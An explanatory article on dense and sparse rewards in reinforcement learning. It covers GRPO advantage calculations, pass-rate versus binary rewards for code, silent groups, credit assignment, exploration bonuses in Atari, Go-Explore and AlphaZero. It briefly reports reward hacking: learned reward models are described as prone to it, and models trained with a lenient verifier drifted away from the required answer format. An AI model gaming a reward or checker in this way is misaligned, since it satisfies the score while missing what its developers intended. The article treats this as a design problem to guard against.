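# Dense and sparse rewards in reinforcement learning, and what partial credit changes

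## What makes a reward dense or sparse?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning has been used to build game-playing programs and robot controllers, and it is now a standard late stage in training large language models, especially for mathematics and programming.

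A sparse reward is the same, usually zero, for nearly all attempts and rises only on full success. For example, a maze might give one point at the exit and nothing anywhere else. A dense reward arrives along the way or takes many values, so it often differs between attempts or between steps and gives the learner more information. Designers can often make a sparse reward dense by adding partial credit, a score between zero and full marks for an attempt that meets part of the goal. However, a partial score is only a proxy for the full success that designers want.

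### From reward to update

The policy is the system being trained, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in each situation. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, and the return is the sum of the rewards collected during it, often with later rewards counted for less. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms for text. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a verifier, a program that checks the attempt, scores the finished sequence. When the only reward comes at the end, the return equals that reward.

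Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. For a prompt x and a sampled answer y, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update of REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, as

(R(x, y) − b(x)) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces answer y to prompt x, and the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small parameter change raises that probability fastest. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward on that prompt. The advantage, R − b, multiplies the gradient. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below it. If the two are equal, the answer has no effect on the update.

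The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single reward for the answer multiplies every token's term by the same number, whether or not the token was useful. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused the result, and one number per answer does little to solve it.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. The earlier standard method, PPO, trains a second network to predict it, typically one of about the policy's own size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several rollouts for the same problem, 64 in that work, and lets them serve as each other's baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

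A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that a group whose rewards are all equal gets advantages of zero instead of causing a division by zero. Because of the division, rewards of 0 or 1 produce practically the same advantages as rewards of 0 or 100. Only an answer's value relative to other answers to the same prompt matters, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

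### Four programs and ten tests

Suppose a policy writes four programs for one problem, and they pass 0, 4, 9 and 10 of its ten unit tests (small automatic checks that code returns the expected output). *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the two usual ways to score them. The binary reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed.

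The group's mean reward is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.433 under the binary reward, and 0.575 with a standard deviation of 0.402 under the pass rate. The last two columns below show the same calculation for a group without the perfect program.

| Tests passed | Binary reward | Binary advantage | Pass-rate reward | Pass-rate advantage | Binary advantage, no perfect program | Pass-rate advantage, no perfect program |
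|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.0 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.18 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.4 | −0.43 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +0.81 | 0 | +1.27 |
| 10 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.06 | – | – |

(Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G, the group size, when they compute the standard deviation. With four programs that shrinks every advantage by 13% and leaves the signs and the zeros alone.)

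When the group includes the perfect program, the binary reward gives the program that passes nine tests the same negative advantage as the one that passes none. The pass rate gives it a positive advantage, nearly as large as the perfect program's. Without the perfect program, every binary reward equals the group mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. The pass rate still produces an update, but it now most strongly reinforces a wrong program. That may help if the program is one line away from correct, but a program whose method can never pass the tenth test would also score 0.9.

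The final measurement usually gives no partial credit at all. For code it is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts fully solves the problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by generating n programs, with n at least k, counting the c programs that pass every test, and averaging over problems the quantity

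1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random draw of k programs contains no correct one. For the four programs above, n = 4 and c = 1, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 0.5. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)² gives 0.44, and on average it comes out too low. The gap between one attempt and many can be wide: Codex, the OpenAI model for which Chen and colleagues devised the test, solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

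### Three meanings of "dense"

The pass rate in the example can take eleven values, but it arrives only once, after the program is complete. Writers use "dense" for three different properties, so whether this reward counts as dense depends on which one they mean.

Some authors use density to mean how often reward arrives during an attempt. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define reward density as the share of a task's possible transitions, its moves from one state to another, that pay more than the base reward. A task is sparse when that share is above zero but far below one. They set no threshold, so the definition can rank tasks by density but not classify each one as dense or sparse. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the term similarly, describing a single verifier score at the end of an answer as sparse and reward as denser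 when intermediate steps are scored. By this standard, every outcome reward is sparse, no matter how many different scores it can give, because it is computed only from the finished attempt. A process reward, by contrast, is given for individual steps.

How often rewards occur is, by itself, a poor guide to how difficult a task is. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) illustrate this in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* by adding the same positive constant to the reward at every step. The reward is then never zero, but the learner has no more information about which action to take. This assumes that all attempts have the same length, since otherwise the constant favours longer ones. Molinghen and Lenaerts show the same thing with a small maze in which 3 of the 101 transitions give a reward. Blocking up to four of the unrewarded transitions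 raised the density slightly, to as much as 3 in 97, but random exploration then reached the exit less often.

Sparse reward is also easy to confuse with delayed reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes them by whether actions affect the outcome. When reward is delayed, actions often do affect the outcome, but only later. In a sparse task, the outcome is the same whatever the actions, except in rare cases.

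A second property is the number of values a reward can take. The binary reward has two, and the pass rate has one more than the number of tests, though these may not all occur in practice. If the tests for a problem all checked much the same thing, programs would tend to pass all or none, and the pass rate would be nearly binary. Li and colleagues found that, during training, 77.5% of the groups in which rewards differed contained at least three distinct pass rates.

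Partial credit may need only a few levels to provide most of its benefit. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, trained a customer-service agent that looks up orders and edits a database, and scored it by how much of the final database was right. On their main measure, this continuous score beat a binary one by 0.079, and rounding it to three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the gain. They attribute most of the benefit to groups in which every attempt failed, where any difference in score between attempts is better than none. They studied a single policy update with five random seeds, so the result doesn't show what happens over longer training.

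That points to the property GRPO depends on, which is how often the reward differs between the attempts the current policy makes. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, call it active-group density, the fraction of groups in which a reward yields nonzero advantages. Suppose the reward is binary and each of G attempts succeeds with probability p. All of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so a group is mixed with probability

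1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts per group, a policy that succeeds half the time gets a mixed group, with both successes and failures, 99% of the time. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, that chance falls below 8%, though at 99% the policy has little left to learn. Increasing the group size to 32 raises the chance to 28% for the policy with a 1% success rate.

For graded rewards, the natural measure is the variance of the reward over the policy's own outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this variance equals half the expected squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled outputs. For a binary reward with success probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) notes that this peaks when half the attempts succeed.

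### The same reward for a beginner and an expert

The task and its designer mostly determine how often rewards come and how many values they take, but how often rewards differ between attempts also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that the same reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, can give clearly different scores to one language model's outputs and nearly identical scores to another's.

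Clay and colleagues show how sharp the effect can be. They rewarded several models for producing a particular film quotation, with full reward for the exact line, no partial credit, and a penalty for excess length. Qwen2-7B produced the line 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards, while Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to only 10%. At those starting rates, the formula above gives a group of eight both successes and failures about 25% of the time for the first model and 4% for the second. A model with a lower starting rate isn't necessarily weaker in general. Qwen3-8B, the largest model tested, never produced the line in 10,000 samples and never learned it. Learning depends on coverage, the probability that a model gives to successful answers before training.

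The same split appears between tasks. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), 1,000 training steps on a binary reward raised a video-generating model's success rate on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, its success rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

Density can also change within a single run. Zheng and colleagues trained models to call software tools in a prescribed format, with a binary reward for getting the format right. Groups of attempts with both successes and failures became common as the models began to master the format, which was also when the models improved fastest. These groups then grew rarer as nearly every attempt succeeded.

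### Games, proofs, code and prose

Games cover almost the whole range from dense to sparse rewards. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) contrasts two Atari games: Pacman gives a small reward for every pellet, while the first room of Montezuma's Revenge gives rewards only for picking up a key and for leaving. In chess, according to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a reward of 0 or 1 for the result is much simpler to design than a reward for each move.

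In its simplest use, a proof checker accepts or rejects a complete formal proof. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to write such proofs. It collects samples with nonzero advantage in a buffer and updates the model only once there are enough of them.

No program can check open-ended writing, so the score comes from a reward model or from a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. The score normally arrives once, at the end of the text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) partly attributes the success of training on human feedback to the fact that such scores, though rare, are usually informative. How informative they are depends on how the grader reports them. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass-or-fail version of the rubric gave a nonzero reward to only 21 of 6,000 answers,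 and an answer that earned 92% of the rubric's points got nothing. Graded versions rewarded 62.2% of answers. Pass-or-fail scoring was less severe in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), where the task was rewriting text and 18.34% of groups of eight answers got no reward at all.

| Task | How often reward arrives | How many values it can take | How often it differs between attempts |
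|---|---|---|---|
| Games | From every few moves (Pacman) to once at the end (chess) | Two for a bare result, many for a running score | Often where points come steadily; rarely for a weak policy facing a distant goal |
| Formal proofs | Usually once, for the complete proof | Two | Only on theorems that the policy proves in some attempts and not in others |
| Unit-tested code | Once, after the tests have run | Two (binary), or the number of tests plus one (pass rate) | Binary: only if some programs pass everything and others do not. Pass rate: also when all fail by different margins |
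| Open-ended writing | Usually once, at the end of the text | Many from a reward model or weighted rubric, two from a pass-or-fail verdict | Often with graded scores; almost never if the pass mark is out of the policy's reach |

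## Why does a sparse reward slow learning?

A sparse reward slows learning mainly because early attempts almost never succeed. As a result, the first success is hard to find, most groups of attempts produce no update, the average update is small, and each result provides little information. Even when success is common, credit assignment stays difficult because a single score doesn't show which steps earned it.

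### Finding the first success

Consider a lock with ten two-way switches that opens in only one of its 2^10 = 1,024 settings. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, someone who picks settings at random needs 1,024 tries on average. Now add a display that shows how many switches, counting from the left up to the first mistake, are correct. The solver can settle the switches one at a time, and trying both positions of each takes at most twenty tries. (Eleven are enough for a solver who flips the first wrong switch after every try.)

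Suppose a task has n steps, and an attempt gets each step right with probability b, independently of the others. The whole attempt succeeds with probability p = b^n, so the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which grows exponentially with n. A learner that gets feedback on each step, and can keep the steps it has right, needs at most about n/b attempts on average. With 100 steps and b = 0.9, that is about 111 attempts instead of about 38,000.

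Raising starting skill only slightly, from b = 0.9 to b = 0.95, cuts the 38,000 attempts to about 170. The steps of real tasks are rarely independent, and many tasks have several routes to a correct result, so these figures illustrate how the number of attempts grows but don't predict it for any particular task.

### Groups that produce no update

A group whose binary rewards are all equal gives GRPO no update. The probability of such a silent group is one minus that of a mixed group:

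(1 − p)^G + p^G

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001 and each group has G = 16 attempts, 98.4% of groups contain no success and leave the policy unchanged. The policy has to generate about 63 groups, or roughly 1,000 attempts, for each group that changes it.

That calculation is for one problem. Applying it to the average success rate over a whole training set underestimates the share of silent groups, because problems differ in difficulty. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 50%, yet all of its groups are silent. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, proved that variation in difficulty can only raise the silent share above the share calculated from the average. They measured the effect in a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.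 Based on the average success rate of 32.5%, 56% of groups of two should have been silent. In fact 90% were, because the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%.

Larger groups help. In the same study, a logged run with four attempts per problem had 69% silent groups, and 200 training steps raised its accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%. With eight attempts per problem, accuracy reached 81.7%. Nie and colleagues also replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that every success gets an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, even in silent groups. With four attempts per problem, accuracy then averaged 73.8%, though individual runs ranged from 64.6% to 90.1%. An all-failed group still contains no example of what to do instead, so making its failures less likely raises the success probability on average, but only slightly when success is very rare.

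Another remedy is dynamic sampling, used in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The system generates attempts for more problems than it needs, discards every problem whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, and continues until the batch is full. Adding this step after several other improvements raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

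The system has to generate and check the silent groups before it can discard them, which takes computation. On software-repair tasks, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, found that only about 26 of 64 groups per batch were usable for a 14-billion-parameter model, and 31 of 64 for a 32-billion-parameter one. A training step took about 27 minutes for the smaller model. *DAPO* reports little change in total training time, because the model needed fewer updates and because the longest answers determine how long generation takes. But Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, point out that results for dynamic sampling normally count learning steps, and the number of sampling steps can be several times larger.

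They also calculate what it would cost to keep sampling a single problem until it has produced both a success and a failure. The average number of attempts is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

which is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.1 and about 1,000 at p = 0.001. DAPO avoids the worst of this by moving on to another problem, but then the model learns nothing from the problem it left behind.

Some methods try to avoid the waste earlier. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes GRESO, which uses results from earlier passes through the data to predict which problems will give silent groups, and skips those problems before generating anything. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) also estimates each problem's difficulty first, and keeps the problems of intermediate difficulty.

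*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems with no successful attempt and relative performance. That fits the idea that groups in which every attempt fails slow learning. But a model that is weaker for some other reason would also fail more problems, so the correlation can't establish causation.

### Small and noisy gradients

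Even without groups, the average update is small when success is rare. Take the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable number θ, the success logit, that sets its success probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

If success earns 1 and failure 0, the expected reward is p itself. Its gradient is

dp/dθ = e^(−θ) / (1 + e^(−θ))² = p(1 − p)

When the probability of success p is 0.5, the gradient is 0.25. When p is 0.001, the gradient is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller. In REINFORCE without a baseline, a success pushes θ up by 1 − p, which is almost 1 when p is small, and a failure leaves θ unchanged. The gradient is small at p = 0.001 because these large updates happen only once in 1,000 attempts on average.

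The success rate therefore rises slowly at first. If θ follows this gradient with a small, fixed learning rate, going from a success rate of 0.1% to 10% takes about 75 times as long as going from 10% to 50%.

The updates are also noisy. At p = 0.001, the standard deviation of a single attempt's update is about 32 times its mean, so the learner must average about 1,000 attempts to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the mean. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation already equals the mean for a single attempt.

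GRPO partly corrects for the small gradient by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *SPPO* (2026) derives that, in a large group, a success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)), so successes count for more when they are rare. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) show that the division changes the factor in the gradient from p(1 − p) to its square root, which narrows the gap between p = 0.5 and p = 0.001 from 250-fold to 16-fold. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), versions of GRPO that subtract the mean but skip the division keep the original factor.

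In practice the correction is weaker, because the group is too small to measure a success rate of 0.001. One success among 16 attempts looks like a rate of 6%, and most groups have no success to amplify. For the one-number policy and groups of 16, the gap is still about 125-fold. The updates that do occur can also be unreliable. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when a group has one success, the update's entire positive signal comes from that attempt. If the attempt reached the right answer by luck, GRPO reinforces it anyway.

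Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, proved a related result for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model had to apply a sequence of operations in the right order and got a reward only for the correct final state. It could learn short sequences, but beyond a critical length the gradient at the start of training became exponentially small. The model could still learn longer sequences through supervised training that showed it the intermediate states. The barrier applies when a nearly random policy trains only on long problems, and mixing in easier problems can help the model learn harder ones.

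### Bits per episode

Information theory gives another way to measure the problem. The result of a pass-or-fail attempt carries, on average, at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5, where the result is least predictable. At p = 0.01 it is 0.08 bits. At p = 0.001 it is 0.011 bits, so the learner needs nearly 90 attempts to collect a single bit. By comparison, showing the model a correct answer that it would have produced with probability 0.001 provides log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, at once.

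The table puts the different effects of a low success rate side by side.

| Success probability p | Average attempts per success | Silent groups, G = 16 | Gradient p(1 − p) | Bits per attempt, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 85.1% | 0.010 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 18.5% | 0.090 | 0.469 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.250 | 1 |

In 2025, John Schulman, a co-inventor of PPO, used this kind of counting in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* to explain why reinforcement learning needs so few adjustable parameters. LoRA leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, training could supply at most 320,000 bits, and even the smallest add-on for the eight-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters. As the argument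 predicts, training the smallest add-ons worked as well as training the full model. This shows that a small add-on has enough capacity, but it doesn't measure how many bits the model took in.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of computation than pretraining. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, each token provides up to 16 bits of information early on and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit, and an agent on a long task may write a million. The essay suggests that this is why reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the tasks that developers train on but less broad improvement than pretraining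 did.

Partial credit raises the limit on how much information a reward can carry. A pass rate over ten tests has eleven possible values, so it can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though according to the essay, a model probably couldn't use more than a few of them. Extra bits are useful only if they contain information about how to succeed.

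That point is central to a reply, the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which accepts the count but argues that bits from different sources differ in value. Most of what a model learns by predicting text has little to do with any given task, whereas every bit of a success-or-failure result concerns the task. As evidence, the post notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. The post acknowledges that its explanation is speculative, and that a few bits are enough only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, so a model could not learn a skill such as language this way.

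### One score for thousands of tokens

A success rate of 50% maximizes the information in each result, but it doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a solution goes wrong only in its last step, GRPO penalizes the good steps too.

Rewarding only the final answer makes the learning signal for each step noisy. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the policy gets each right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. The policy succeeds 35% of the time, and a failed attempt contains 8.5 correct steps on average. If the baseline equals the success rate, every step in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.65, and every step in a failed attempt, right or wrong, gets −0.35.

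A correct first step raises the chance of success from 34.9% to 38.7%, so its advantage should be about 0.04. In any one attempt, however, it gets +0.65 or −0.35, depending on the nine steps that follow. Only the average over many attempts approaches the right value, and it takes about 160 attempts for the standard error of that average to fall to 0.04.

A longer training run, or a larger batch, supplies the necessary attempts. Good steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so their small positive average accumulates while the luck of the other steps cancels out. But the number of attempts needed grows quickly with the length of the task. If the same 35% success rate came from 100 steps instead of ten, each correct step would matter about a tenth as much, and it would take about 17,000 attempts to distinguish its average from noise. Real training is faster than this suggests,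 because a model learns about many steps from each attempt and the same skill often helps with several of them.

A learned value function can reduce the noise. It predicts the expected final reward, V(s), from each point in an attempt, and each step's credit is the change in that prediction. In the ten-step example, a perfect value function would rise from 0.349 to 0.387 after a correct first step, so that step would immediately receive its credit of about 0.04. After a mistake the value would fall to zero, so the mistaken step would be penalized and later steps would not.

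PPO, the method that GRPO simplified, commonly uses a version of this called generalized advantage estimation. *DAPO* gives the formula, which starts from the one-step change

δ_t = R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and adds up later changes with decreasing weight:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

R_t is any reward at step t, and γ sets how much later rewards count. λ controls how much the method relies on the value function V. At λ = 0, a step's advantage depends only on the immediate change in prediction, which removes the noise from later steps but passes on any error in V. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage is the total reward from step t onwards minus V(s_t), and the noise returns. The value function must also be trained on the same sparse results, and Xu and Ding describe its training as notoriously unstable.

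SPO uses a simpler baseline, a running estimate of each problem's success rate. Subtracting this estimate from the reward removes the variation caused by drawing an easy or a hard problem. In SPO's experiments, this cut the variance of the learning signal by nearly half compared with the raw rewards. Every token in an answer still gets the same advantage, so the baseline doesn't reduce the noise between steps.

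### The case for sparse rewards

Despite these drawbacks, a plain right-or-wrong reward is now common in training language models on mathematics and code, partly because it directly rewards the intended result. *DAPO* gives +1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and −1 otherwise. It avoids a learned reward model because such models are prone to reward hacking. Its developers also rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a simple rule can check reliably.

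The check is still only as exact as its rules, and it doesn't assess how the model reached the answer. Singh and colleagues used a verifier that preferred answers in a marked box but also accepted a final number outside one. During training, the models gradually stopped using the box. A stricter verifier prevented this without lowering accuracy.

A binary check also takes little compute. To score intermediate steps, Singh and colleagues had the model complete each partial solution several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. These completions used 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, training on final answers alone allowed 584 updates instead of 50, and the resulting model was 14.3 percentage points more accurate. Other ways of scoring steps use less compute, but any denser reward has to improve learning enough to justify the compute it uses.

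Learning from a sparse reward can be fast once success is reasonably common. At a success rate of 20%, 97% of groups of 16 attempts contain both successes and failures. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, language models often show strong gains after as few as ten updates, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. The post also reports that developers increasingly use "mid-training", in which the model first learns from examples similar to the target task until it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

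## What rewards do games provide?

Game rewards range from points every few seconds to a single win or loss at the end. Programs that mastered games with sparse rewards rarely relied on those rewards alone. Some received bonuses for reaching new places, some restarted from promising positions, and the strongest Go and chess programs used the final result as a training target for every move.

### Points in Atari games

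Since 2012, researchers have tested learning programs on a suite of 57 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. One such program, DeepMind's 2015 deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the future score each joystick action will lead to. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a fixed probability it acts at random to find new ways to score.

Random play can earn points in Breakout, where every brick the ball hits adds to the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists scores of 1.6 for random play, 27.9 for a human tester and 303.9 for DQN. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player collects keys and treasure in a series of dangerous rooms, random play scored 25, the human 4,182 and DQN only 50.

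The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge comes from picking up a key. To reach it, the player must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

Improvements to DQN barely helped with this game at first. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists scores between 13 and 84 for DQN and seven later methods or variants. By 2018, ordinary methods could reliably reach about 2,500 points, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). Even random play finds the key eventually, so a program that plays enough has some successes to learn from.

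### Bonuses for novelty

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching situations that the agent has rarely met. The reward at step t becomes

r_t = e_t + i_t

where e_t is the game's own reward and i_t is the bonus. If a game has few possible situations, a program can count its n visits to each one and set the bonus to 1/√n. Atari games have so many possible screens that most occur at most once, so plain counting fails.

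Burda and colleagues instead use two neural networks to measure how familiar a screen is, a method called random network distillation. The first network has fixed random weights and converts each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits, and the agent receives its squared error as a bonus. The error is small on screens like those the second network has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones, so a new room gives frequent rewards that fade as the room becomes familiar.

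With this bonus, PPO averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 without it and 4,753 for an average human. An agent that received only the bonus still found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

But novelty is only loosely related to progress. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors, which means giving up the immediate points for opening easier ones. Agents with the novelty bonus rarely saved the keys. Once they had collected the points they could reliably get, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, possibly because they had rarely experienced such dangerous moments.

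The choice of what to predict matters too. Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, and that agent scored only 400. It kept moving between two rooms because randomness in the controls made it impossible to predict which room it would end up in. The random-network bonus avoids this problem because its target depends only on the current screen.

DeepMind's Agent57 combined random network distillation with a second bonus for situations that are new within the current game. In March 2020 it became the first learning agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) give two reasons why earlier agents had fallen short on a few games for so long. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall require extensive exploration. In Skiing and Solaris, the difficulty is credit assignment, because rewards come long after the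 actions that earned them. Novelty bonuses don't solve credit assignment, so Agent57 also learns how far ahead to count rewards in each game.

### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

Go-Explore, which appeared in *Nature* in 2021, keeps a record of promising places and goes back to them. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier methods failed for two reasons: they lost track of places worth exploring further, and they took random actions on the way back, so they often never arrived. Go-Explore repeats the following procedure:

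1. Choose a saved situation from an archive, with a preference for promising ones. At the start, the archive contains only the beginning of the game.
2. Return to it exactly, by restoring the game emulator's saved state.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions. Each has a 95% chance of repeating the one before, so that the agent keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. Shrink and simplify each screen encountered, so that similar screens fall into the same "cell".
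5. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, replace the saved route.

This produces a list of actions, which may fail if the game responds slightly differently. A second phase therefore trains a policy that can cope with variation, using a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method. Training starts just before the end of a successful route, where a few correct actions earn the reward. Each time the agent succeeds often enough, the starting point moves a little earlier, until the agent can play the whole route from the beginning.

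Salimans and Chen tested the idea on a toy task with N positions in a row, where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Random exploration needs on the order of 2^N steps to find the reward at the end, while moving the start backwards needs on the order of N². For N = 20, those are about a million steps and about 400. On Montezuma's Revenge, their agent learned from a single human demonstration and scored 74,500. Its average fell to 10,000 under "sticky actions", a standard test in which the game randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

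The programs' scores below all come from tests with sticky actions.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, game reward only | 2,497 | 0 |
| PPO with random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with game-specific cells, returning by playing | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore with game-specific cells, restoring saved states | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

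The last two versions define cells by features such as the room number, the agent's position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the keys it holds. On that game, these features raised the score about 40-fold when the program could restore saved states, with no change to the game's rewards. The new score exceeded the human world record of 1.2 million. The improvement depended heavily on human knowledge of which differences between situations matter.

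A simulated robot arm provided a more controlled test of returning. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only if it succeeded. PPO never found a reward in a billion frames. Neither did a method that gave bonuses for novelty, even though it used the same cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found successful routes with a fiftieth of the experience, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

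### Learning Go and chess from the result alone

Go and chess have no official running score. Traditional chess programs compute their own by adding up hand-weighted features, such as the value of each side's pieces and the safety of the king. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules of thumb that worked well for Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), learned without human games or such rules of thumb. It won 100–0 against the earlier AlphaGo program that had beaten a champion. Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

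AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the finished game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Self-play keeps this reward informative. A beginner who faced a champion would lose nearly every game and learn little from the results. AlphaZero plays both sides with the same network, so its opponent is always equally strong, and every game that isn't a draw gives the network both a win and a loss to learn from. AlphaGo Zero also kept its games close. Its best version so far generated them, and a new version took over once it won 55% of the games in a test match.

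Decisive results can still become scarce as the players improve. In chess, good play often leads to a draw, and AlphaZero drew 72 of its 100 match games against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

AlphaZero also learns from every position in a game, not only the last one. Its neural network takes a position s and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the final result. After a game, training moves v towards the actual result, z, for each position in the game. A typical game of Go lasts about 150 moves, so one result can supply about 150 training targets.

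These targets all repeat a single result, so they are as noisy as any other score for a whole attempt. But over many games, v becomes a useful estimate of how good a position is before the game ends.

The network's move probabilities get a target from tree search. Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many possible continuations. It favours moves that have a high probability under the network, lead to positions with a high estimated value, or have received few visits. The search then produces its own distribution over moves, π, from how often it visited each one. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually better than the network's first guess. Training minimizes

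l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

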